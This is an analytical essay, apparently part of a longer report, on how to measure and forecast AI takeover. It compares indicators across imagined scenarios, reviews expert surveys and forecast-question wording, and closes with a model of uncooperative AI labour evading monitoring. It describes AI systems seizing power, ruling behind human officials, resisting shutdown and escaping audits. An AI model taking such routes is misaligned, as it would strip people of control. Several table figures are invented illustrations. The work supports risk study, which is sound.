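The table below applies the five measures to six cases, three of which resemble Greenblatt's scenarios. Where people lose control, the readings come from a year before they lose the ability to reverse the change, so a measure that reacts only afterwards counts as a miss. The readings and the alarm levels are invented illustrations. The alarm goes off when:

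- AI systems produce more than half of national output.
- AI systems allocate more than half of compute without human approval.
- AI systems' judgment settles more than half of major decisions, whoever signs them.
- AI systems could fire more than half of the country's weapons unaided.
- Losing its AI systems would cost the country more than six months of output (the chokepoint measure).

"Quiet" means that a measure correctly raises no alarm.

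| Case | Do people lose control? | Output | Compute | Decisions | Weapons | Chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most work, but people can stop it | No | 80%: false alarm | 70%: false alarm | 20%: quiet | 5%: quiet | 2 months: quiet |
| AI systems gain most property peacefully | Yes | 85%: detected | 80%: detected | 65%: detected | 5%: missed | 9 months: detected |
| AI rules a state behind human officials | Yes | 20%: missed | 20%: missed | 80%: detected | 5%: missed | 1 month: missed |
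| AI seizes power while GDP grows and people survive | Yes | 20%: missed | 30%: missed | 25%: missed | 60%: detected | 2 months: missed |
| A few people rule through loyal AI | Most people do | 30%: missed | 15%: missed | 5%: missed | 70%: detected | 3 months: missed |
| AI controls one vital system | Over that system | 3%: missed | 2%: missed | 4%: missed | 0%: missed | 8 months: detected |

In a country where AI does most of the work but people can still stop it, the output and compute measures are high because so much is automated. Neither measure shows whether the country could go back to working without AI. The chokepoint measure is low only because the country keeps trained staff in reserve. If it let them go, the measure would rise, and it would be doubtful that people could still stop the AI.

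When AI systems gain most property peacefully, human soldiers keep their weapons, so the weapons measure misses the change. Those soldiers can do little to preserve human control if AI-owned companies supply their fuel, food and ammunition. A simple register of legal ownership would detect the change only in this case, because here the law has let AI systems own property.

The state with human officials at the front resembles a future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which politicians still nominally decide but ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The decisions measure detects this only if analysts test how much the AI advice determines what officials sign, for example by randomising the advice. The chokepoint measure misses it because it is based on lost output, and ministries produce a small part of national output. Lost output is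 therefore a poor unit for measuring dependence in government.

The violent seizure is the hardest to foresee. The weapons measure detects it because the AI systems in this example use weapons the country has already automated. All five measures would miss a seizure that used hacked or secretly built weapons. GDP growth afterwards might reassure an analyst who looked only at the economy.

When a few people rule through loyal AI, the weapons alarm correctly signals danger but wrongly indicates that AI holds the power. The rulers make the major decisions themselves, and the AI systems obey them. To see that the threat comes from the rulers, an analyst would need to count how few people it takes to use the weapons.

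An AI system that runs only the electricity grid accounts for very little output, compute or decision-making and has no weapons. Of the five measures, only the chokepoint measure could detect the power this system holds.

Lowering the four alarm levels set as percentages to 10 per cent would turn six of the eight misses by output and compute into detections. But it would also set off alarms in almost any country that had adopted AI widely, and the decisions measure would raise a false alarm in the first case.

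### Combining measures in an index

A composite index combines several measures into one number, which is convenient but can hide what matters most. For example, the proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track the power that universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments hold over one another. It builds on Dahl's scheme and would score, for each pair of groups, the resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side stands to lose.

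The index's designers have not yet chosen its indicators or how to weight them. They would ask a panel of experts, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of anonymous surveys and see a summary of everyone's views between rounds, until their answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it harder for high-status participants to dominate. But agreement doesn't show that the weights are right, and nobody can check them against past cases because no country has yet lost control to AI. Some of the experts would also work for technology companies whose power the index measures.

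The bigger problem for takeover forecasts is that all four groups are human. If AI systems came to rule a state while its officials appeared to be in charge, the index could show the government as powerful as ever. *The Digital Gorilla* instead treats AI as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, and considers five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. An index built this way could at least record power moving to AI.

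The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of actors. Suppose AI systems score 90 out of 100 on the measure for weapons and 20 on each of the other four measures.

| Rule | Result | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34 | Less of one kind of power makes up for more of another |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 27 | AI systems need all five kinds together |
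| Maximum | 90 | Any one kind is enough |

The maximum of the five measures seems best for warning of takeover, because AI systems that could defeat every army wouldn't need a large share of GDP. But it produces more false alarms. If each measure has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent.

The geometric mean suits questions such as whether AI systems could survive without people, because they would need chips, electricity and repairs all at once, and a score of zero for any of these makes the whole index zero. The arithmetic mean is reasonable for tracking how widely a country uses AI, but it is a poor warning of danger, because four low scores can keep the average low even when a fifth is dangerously high.

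The weights experts choose can change the result almost as much as the choice of formula. If the panel gave weapons 60 per cent of the weight and the other measures 10 per cent each, the arithmetic mean would rise from 34 to 62. If it gave weapons only 5 per cent, the mean would fall to about 24.

The geometric mean also gives a different picture depending on whether the analyst scores AI's power or people's. If people hold whatever AI systems don't, their scores are 80, 80, 80, 80 and 10, with a geometric mean of 53. This is well below the 73 left over when the AI systems' mean of 27 is subtracted from 100. Low scores pull a geometric mean down, so the country looks safer when the analyst scores AI than when the analyst scores people. To detect a loss of human control, it would be better to score human control directly.

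An equally weighted index can count the same thing twice. Output and compute have the same verdict in all six cases in the table, so an index that includes both gives extra weight to how much AI a country uses. An index also describes only one moment, but Kulveit and colleagues expect influence in one part of society to help AI systems gain influence in others. A country with only one score of 90 now may have several high scores a few years later. Anyone who publishes an index should therefore also publish the separate scores and their trends.

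### Which measures lead and which lag

Decision rights and chokepoints are the measures most likely to give early warning of gradual disempowerment. AI systems can be making most major decisions, and staff can forget how to work without them, years before anyone tries to reverse the change and fails. The share of weapons that AI systems could fire without human help and the number of people needed to use the rest are better early indicators of a sudden takeover.

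AI's share of output will rise before people lose control only if AI gains power through the economy, and even then falling prices may delay the rise. Labour's share of income could change earlier, but with many false alarms. The surest signs of takeover are compute that people can't switch off and force that AI systems hold against orders, but these signs appear last. Both may stay at zero until the day AI systems stop obeying.

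No pair of measures detects all five losses of control in the table, but two pairs detect four. Decisions with weapons misses only the AI system that controls the grid, and weapons with chokepoints misses only the state with human officials at the front. A forecaster who can track three measures should probably choose decisions, weapons and chokepoints, which together detect all five.

Pairs can also reduce false alarms if the forecaster waits for both measures to pass their alarm levels. Output alone gives a false alarm when AI does most work but people can still stop it. Pairing output with chokepoints avoids this false alarm and still detects AI systems peacefully gaining most property. But this pair would miss every other loss in the table, so it suits a response that would do serious harm if triggered by mistake.

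All five measures would miss the loss of control at the planning office that AI-written objections had halted, because the town lost power that no AI system gained. To detect that kind of loss, analysts would have to pick policies that a clear majority wanted to change, then record how many changed and how long it took.

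## Writing a takeover forecast question

Published forecasts of AI takeover rarely use any of these measures. Most are about deaths, economic collapse or "disempowerment", and two people who expect the same future can give very different answers if they are asked about different outcomes.

The best-known wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, the 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

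An answer of 5 per cent could come from someone who fears extinction and thinks disempowerment impossible, or from someone who believes the opposite. The question also doesn't define "disempowerment". Two researchers could both expect humanity to choose AI successors, but one who would welcome them might not count this as disempowerment, while the other might.

To check how much the wording mattered, the organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the medians were all 5 or 10 per cent. Because the groups differ only by chance, random assignment isolates the effect of wording in a way that comparing separate surveys doesn't, even when their questions are nearly the same.

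| Who answered | Median |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| 241 AI language models, November 2026 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | between 40% and 60% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists four likely reasons for the Harvard audience's high figure. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a version of the question with an added remark about "unimpeded" AI. AI had also progressed for more than two years since the researchers' survey.

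The language models were given the researchers' exact wording. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since they had probably been trained on the published surveys. Of their explanations, 18 per cent referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

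### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

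The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. From start to end, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The disagreement looked very different on other questions.

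| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 32% | 1% |
| Will AI outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100? | 88% | 90% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2045 | 2450 |

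Asking about mass death instead of existential catastrophe multiplied the sceptics' forecast by about eight and the concerned group's by only 1.6. The ratio of the concerned group's forecast to the sceptics' fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap between them grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that sceptics may have doubted that AI could reach people in remote places, or expected society to respond before everyone died.

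The two groups almost agreed about how capable AI would become this century, yet their dates for displacement were 405 years apart. Much of the dispute seems to be about how capability turns into power. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived.

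Debate changed few participants' minds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a "takeover" that didn't meet the definition, so the drop in their forecast overstates how much more optimistic they became.

The groups also looked for events by 2030 that would narrow the gap between their forecasts. One of the best was an evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected that learning whether this had happened would reduce the gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem likely to narrow it much, which is another reason not to rely on AI's share of GDP in a takeover forecast.

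### What the displacement question left open

The displacement question came closest to asking about AI's share of power. It asked when, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023.

That comparison doesn't give a measure. People could compare themselves with other species by land, biomass or the ability to kill, and each would set a different threshold for AI. There is also no outside judge, because participants were predicting what they themselves would one day agree with.

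A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement included people deferring to AI advisers that represent their interests, gradually turning themselves into AI, or carefully choosing AI successors. The Institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. A concerned participant who gave a date of 2045 could therefore have been forecasting a disaster or a future in which people defer to AI advisers that serve them well.

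The definition of existential catastrophe was clearer but left out most of the takeovers that worry some researchers. Greenblatt, whose scenarios leave many survivors and a growing economy, estimated that the definition covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. Someone who shared this view and put the chance of such a takeover at 20 per cent would have answered the Institute's question with about 5 per cent. The ratio is one person's guess and can't be used to convert other people's forecasts. Applied to the concerned group's 20 per cent, it would imply an 80 per cent chance of takeover, which perhaps few of them believed.

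### The administrative disempowerment question

The Institute had more success with a question about what AI systems do to people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One asks whether "administrative disempowerment" will happen by 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems in any country do one of the following:

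- freeze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of the population, or 0.5 per cent of GDP, for more than a year
- prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for at least three months
- limit internet access for more than 10 per cent of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5 per cent of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

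Eight superforecasters rated how informative the questions were about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The score depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate and how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is. This question scored 3.55 per cent of the maximum, the second-highest score in the comparison. The highest-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 per cent.

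Experts also found it particularly informative, and thought extinction more than twice as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that only four to six experts forecast each question of this kind. It also notes that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, would have lowered their estimates of the risk if AI caused escalating deaths or damage, mostly because they expected society to respond. The Institute suggests that experts may have expected a weaker response to frozen bank accounts than to deaths.

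This question is much easier to settle than the one about displacement because it gives levels and durations that courts, journalists and election officials could check. Its main weakness is attribution, since the criteria could be met while people remained firmly in charge, for example if a government ordered its AI system to freeze protesters' accounts. The criteria could also go unmet under an AI government that restricted nobody. Because the levels are percentages of any country's population, 100 people would be enough to meet the asset criterion in a country of 10,000.

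In January 2025, the community estimate for the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9 per cent, from only 16 forecasters.

### A probability is not an expected share

Forecasters can also start from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used dozens of them to estimate, over roughly fifty years, the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of current human resources it would control. His averages were about 0.03 to 4 per cent for extinction and 16 to 26 per cent for resources, with each range spanning the geometric and arithmetic means.

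The results depend heavily on what AI is compared to. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. If AI is like humans, that suggests a 50 per cent chance of extinction. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that caused such extinctions, so if AI is like a random great ape, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. If it is like a random primate, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

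Four groups of cases went into his estimate for resources.

| Reference class | Fifty-year arithmetic mean |
|---|---|
| Share of resources that a much more intelligent species takes | 6% |
| Share of resources that governments and companies control | 20% |
| AI's share of the economy, extrapolated from early automation figures | 31% |
| Chance that a major invention transforms society | 14% |

The last row is a probability, and the others are shares. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that treating a probability as another estimate of a share is "quite a different way of thinking". The third row also seems to contain a mistake, since its mean is lower than the smallest estimate that went into it (34 per cent). He calls the exercise rough, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

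Even if these figures were exact, they wouldn't show that takeover is several times more likely than extinction. An expected share is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. The three imaginary forecasts below all have an expected AI share of 20 per cent.

| Forecast | Expected AI share | Chance that AI holds more than half |
|---|---|---|
| AI certainly holds 20% | 20% | 0% |
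| 20% chance that AI holds everything, otherwise nothing | 20% | 20% |
| One-in-three chance that AI holds 60%, otherwise nothing | 20% | 33% |

The expected share of resources held by AI sets an upper limit on the probability that AI holds at least half of them. If AI held at least half with probability p, those futures alone would contribute at least p × 0.5 to the expected share, so p can't be more than twice that share. For Freitas-Groff's expected share of 16 to 26 per cent, the upper limit is between 32 and 52 per cent, and the probability could be as low as zero.

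An expected share of resources also doesn't measure lost control. The forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* calls takeover in this sense broader than existential risk, because AI control of resources could increase what humanity can achieve. Freitas-Groff guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of our future, a rough midpoint between his two estimates.

Fatality estimates can cause the same confusion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that about 50 per cent of people would die in expectation if misaligned AI took over. This doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies. He put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, and expected about 35 per cent of people to die otherwise:

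0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Professionals have made this kind of mistake too. A Forecasting Research Institute report presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts had actually predicted that 23 per cent of their panel would say the state of AI was closest to the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after a reader complained, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

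### Forecasts from 2026

The same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, now provides the most regular expert forecasts of AI risk. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked it about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. Forecasters answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

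| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Deaths are easier to count than power, and a 10 per cent death threshold covers far more disasters than the million-year collapse did. But it excludes a peaceful takeover and includes an accident or war that kills a billion people, even if the survivors keep control of AI. The forecasts, whether high or low, are therefore poor evidence of how likely disempowerment is.

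The panel also forecast an outcome closer to power concentration. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. The question will be resolved using the Economist Intelligence Unit's existing democracy index, so nobody will have to negotiate the answer. However, the answer won't show whether AI caused the change.

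In another question, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that access to Anthropic's models be suspended. The Institute ruled that the order didn't count because of the word "initial", since Anthropic had already released the models.

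### Six choices in writing a question

A question about AI's share of power needs to specify a deadline, who or what counts as the holder, how power is measured, what level counts, how long that level must last, who judges the outcome, and how to treat power that people hand over voluntarily.

The question should specify whether the holder is one AI system, a group that cooperates, or all AI systems together. It should also include the attribution rule, or a dictator's obedient drones may count as an AI takeover. Power concentration needs a separate question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23.5 per cent of experts put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

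The measure in a forecast question should suit the kind of takeover being forecast. For example, a question about a gradual takeover could use AI's share of decision rights, and one about a sudden takeover could use its share of control over weapons. If someone already publishes the measure, forecasters can start from its growth rate instead of relying on intuition alone.

A natural threshold rarely exists, and 50 per cent is mostly a round number, so it makes sense to ask for the chance that AI's share of power will pass each of 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The answers show how the forecaster's probability is spread across possible shares, which also gives a rough expected share. They can also reveal mistakes, such as a higher chance of passing 50 per cent than of passing 25.

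Setting a duration is difficult because disempowerment is supposed to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. No judge can observe permanence by any deadline, so the question can instead require that people try and fail to regain control for a fixed period. Thirty days would exclude most technical failures, while five years would exclude most emergencies but also delay the answer for years.

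Some questions can be resolved using official statistics or an index, but others need people to judge them. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to decide questions that have no other source for an answer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) relies on its panel instead, asking whether more than half of the members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert thought this 80 per cent likely. A majority vote is a clear test, but it requires people to forecast the opinions of a future panel, which might have different members.

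AI systems in power might control the judges or the evidence needed to resolve a takeover question. Nobody would be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about their score has no reason to predict it. Questions about earlier stages of a takeover mostly avoid these problems. For later stages, the judges should work in several countries, and the rules should specify what happens if they can't publish a verdict, without counting their silence as a "no".

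Whether a question counts voluntary transfers of power as takeover can change the answer, even when everything else is clear. One of Greenblatt's scenarios was a peaceful takeover through legal rights and work, but his later definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire through trade with people if they largely honour the deals. Either choice is defensible, but combining forecasts that make different choices would be misleading. It is probably best to count every transfer, then ask separately how likely it is that an informed majority chose it.

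### One vague question, three versions

Suppose someone asks, "Will AI take over by 2040?" The table makes the choices one at a time.

| Choice | The question so far |
|---|---|
| Holder | Will AI systems, counted together, have most of the power in the national government of any G20 country by 2040? |
| Measure | Will their judgment settle most of its major decisions, whoever signs them? |
| Level | Will it settle more than half of all budgets, senior appointments, new laws and changes to the government's own rules? |
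| Duration | Will it do so throughout a two-year period that begins by the end of 2040? |
| Judge | Will a panel of five auditors, chosen in advance from five countries, find this after examining 200 random decisions? |
| Voluntary transfer | The answer is yes whether or not voters approved, and the panel reports separately on whether they did. |

The result is the first of three versions:

1. **Decisions.** Will a two-year period begin by the end of 2040 in which AI systems' judgment settles more than half of the major decisions of a G20 country's national government, according to the panel's audit and whether or not voters approved?
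2. **Defiance.** By the end of 2040, will AI systems that no person is directing keep control of at least 10 per cent of a G20 country's armed drones, or of the world's AI compute, for 30 days against the orders of people legally entitled to switch them off? The panel decides, and a transfer that those people agreed to doesn't count.
3. **Lost control.** Will a five-year period begin by the end of 2040 in which AI systems make most major decisions in a G20 country's government, and people try to take them back through elections, courts or strikes but fail, even though polls show that a clear majority wants to? The panel decides, and the answer can be yes even if voters approved the original transfer.

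A forecaster could give three very different answers without changing her beliefs. In the illustration below, she divides her probability among six futures for the G20 country where AI gains the most power.

| Future | Probability | Decisions | Defiance | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make most major decisions | 58% | No | No | No |
| AI makes most of them, but people could take them back | 25% | Yes | No | No |
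| People try to take them back and fail, because officials never order a shutdown | 6% | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems seize power by force and keep it | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems defy orders for two months, then lose | 3% | No | Yes | No |
| A few people rule through obedient AI | 4% | No | No | No |
| **Her forecast** | | **35%** | **7%** | **10%** |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as her estimate of the chance of AI takeover. The third version is closest to what the term means, but forecasters might not learn the answer until 2045. It would also miss a country whose people could no longer reverse the change but didn't want to reverse it, perhaps because AI systems had persuaded them to accept it.

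The first version is easier to judge and could give an answer years earlier, but 25 of its 35 percentage points come from a future in which people are still in control. If the answer is yes, the forecaster should raise her estimate of the chance that people lose control from 10 per cent to 29 per cent (10 ÷ 35). The second version counts the open conflicts, including one that people win, but misses the 6 per cent of futures in which people lose control without any AI system disobeying an order.

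## Estimating when a threshold will be crossed

Once forecasters have chosen a measure and a threshold, the simplest way for them to estimate the crossing date is to track the ratio of what AI systems hold to what people hold. If AI systems hold a share s of the total, this ratio is s/(1 − s), which statisticians call the odds. A share of 10 per cent has odds of 1/9, and a share of 50 per cent has odds of 1.

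Suppose the odds grow at a constant rate g. After t years they will be:

odds(t) = odds(now) × e^(gt)

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the time T until the share rises from its present level s₀ to a threshold s₁:

T = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] ÷ g

In practice it is easier to count how many times the odds must double and multiply by the doubling time. A share of 1 per cent has odds of 1/99, so the odds must grow 99-fold to reach 50 per cent, which takes 6.6 doublings. (The figures in the worked examples are invented illustrations, except where a named forecaster supplied them.)

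| Measure | Share now | Odds double every | Threshold | Growth needed in the odds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 1% | 2 years | 50% | 99-fold | 13.3 years |
| Economic output | 1% | 2 years | 90% | 891-fold | 19.6 years |
| Compute | 10% | 1 year | 50% | 9-fold | 3.2 years |
| Decisions | 0.1% | 1 year | 50% | 999-fold | 10.0 years |

Extrapolating the share itself would give impossible results. A 1 per cent share that doubled every two years would reach 100 per cent after about 13 years and 200 per cent two years later. Extrapolating the odds (AI's share divided by the remaining share) avoids this, because the odds can grow without limit while the share levels off as it approaches 100 per cent.

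The rate g is the growth rate of AI's part minus the growth rate of people's part. If AI output grows by 45 per cent a year and human output by 3 per cent, the odds double about every two years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that nobody can copy human cognitive powers from one brain to another, and expects AI capabilities to grow much faster. That is a reason to expect g to be positive, which would make AI's share rise, but it doesn't show how fast.

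### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time in the first example.

| Change | Time to threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 years |
| Share now is 0.5% or 2% | 15.3 or 11.2 years |
| Threshold is 25% or 75% | 10.1 or 16.4 years |
| Odds double every 4 years or every year | 26.5 or 6.6 years |

The growth rate has the largest effect on the estimated date, because doubling it roughly halves the wait. Halving or doubling a small starting share moves the date by only about one doubling time. The choice of measure can matter even more, since it changes both the starting share and the growth rate. The compute and decision examples could describe the same country, yet they reach 50 per cent seven years apart.

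How much an input matters also depends on how uncertain it is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a forecast of this form to estimate when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work. If AI labour simply adds to human labour, uplift minus 1 is the ratio of AI labour to human labour, so it behaves like the odds.

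In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months at that rate.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Time to milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Milestone requires an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model | 25 months |
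| Doubling takes 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | 15 months |
| Present uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 months |

The starting level matters most here because the evidence leaves it very uncertain. The starting ratio is 25 times smaller with an uplift of 1.04 than with an uplift of 2. The low figure comes from a study by METR. METR thinks that figure is biased downward, while the staff surveys probably overstate uplift.

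A model's structure can affect a forecast as much as its inputs do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's modelling moved its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, and changed the group's views more than new evidence had.

### Definitions matter more for near dates

Cotra defined adequacy, parity and supremacy in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She says there that for forecasts only a few years away, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple your median forecast".

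The formula shows how this can happen. In the compute example, where the share starts at 10 per cent, it reaches 25 per cent after 1.6 years and 75 per cent after 4.8 years, three times as long. In the decisions example, it reaches them after 8.4 and 11.5 years, so the higher threshold takes only 38 per cent longer. The gap between the thresholds is 3.2 years in both examples, but it makes far more difference to a forecaster who thinks the event is close.

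Cotra's own earlier definition of fully automated AI research illustrates the problem. It required that firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress by less than 25 per cent, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". If human and AI labour added together, this would mean an AI share of more than 75 per cent. METR's *Notes* list a model by Thomas Kwa that uses a threshold of 99 per cent automation of AI research and predicts it will be reached in about 2032. The ratio of AI to human labour has to double as many times to take the AI share from 50 to 99 per cent as to take it from 1 to 50.

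The date also depends on what AI must be able to do. Greenblatt compared Cotra's forecasts with his own in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Cotra's median date was early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in producing AI, including chips and power stations. Greenblatt's medians were early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also covered winning wars. Both expected the second milestone to take more than 1.5 times as long to reach as the first.

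But a much higher threshold made little difference to one of Greenblatt's forecasts. He gave a 30 per cent chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26 per cent for a stricter threshold, at which firing every human would slow research by only about 5 per cent. He expects progress to speed up as AI approaches full automation, so AI might cross the second threshold soon after the first.

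Greenblatt also warns against subtracting one median date from another to find the time between two events. His medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything were about 3.5 years apart. Yet he thought that if parity came before 2035, the second would probably follow about 1.75 years later. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances push the later median further out. A forecaster who gives median dates for AI holding 10 and 50 per cent of power should therefore estimate the time between the two events separately.

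### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

The log-odds formula takes the growth rate as given. David Johnston's 2026 model from EleutherAI, an AI research group, derives that rate from competition between two kinds of AI labour. The model counts only labour used to build future AI systems, so the result is a share of AI development work, not of power in general.

Johnston calls AI labour uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag the behaviour as undesirable, and if the behaviour tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. He counts by task, so a model that behaves this way in 5 per cent of its tasks is not classed as wholly cooperative or wholly uncooperative. In slightly simplified notation, the central equations are:

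q′ = 1.75 × (U/F − q)

U = (1 − O) × [L × (1 − q + h) + k × q]

- q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and q′ is its rate of change.
- U is new uncooperative labour, and F is all new labour after subtracting work that safety measures destroy.
- h is human labour divided by AI labour.
- L is leakage, the rate at which people and cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative AI.
- k is self-propagation, the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour.
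- O is the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have both found and fixed.

The share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new labour. Monitoring by people and cooperative AI raises O, while evasion lowers it. Evasion is a single overall quantity in the model, and it grows with the amount of uncooperative labour and with automation, because larger and faster systems are harder to check.

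The model measures time by growth in AI labour rather than by calendar dates, so it produces the same sequence of shares whether AI progress is fast or slow. To get a date, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how quickly AI labour doubles. Johnston uses a doubling time of five months.

Johnston had to infer most of the other numbers from weak evidence. OpenAI's monitoring of deception and Google DeepMind's audits of simulated tasks suggested that developers observe misbehaviour about 2.5 per cent of the time. He guessed that they see half of it, so he set q at 5 per cent. He put human labour at five times AI labour, and estimated from Anthropic's reports on its models that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. That gives an O of 28 per cent when combined with the guess about observation. He then chose a leakage rate of 6.2 per cent so that the uncooperative share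 would start out roughly steady. He had almost no evidence about self-propagation, so he set k at 1, which gives neither kind of labour an advantage.

With these starting values, the equations give:

U = 0.72 × [0.062 × (0.95 + 5) + 1 × 0.05] ≈ 0.30

New labour totals about 5.92, so about 5 per cent of it is uncooperative and the share barely moves. Once human labour is negligible next to AI labour, h is close to zero. The same calculation gives 0.078 out of 0.98, or 8 per cent, and the share rises. Evasion rises with it, and O falls to about 19 per cent. The uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent. If O had stayed at 28 per cent, it would have settled at about 16 per cent.

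On this central path, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after that, but takes more than five years from the overtaking to pass 20 per cent. Johnston also ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs. In 35 per cent of these runs, the share stayed below 10 per cent in the long term. Among the runs that ended above 20 per cent, the fastest quarter crossed that level within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour, while the slowest quarter took more than three years.

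The 25 per cent figure depends heavily on Johnston's assumption that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. He assumes this because he expects more misbehaviour to become so, though he acknowledges that most of it doesn't reproduce itself effectively today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent. He presents the model as a proof of concept, and it is more useful for showing which unknowns matter than for predicting a date.

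### Tipping points and chosen percentages

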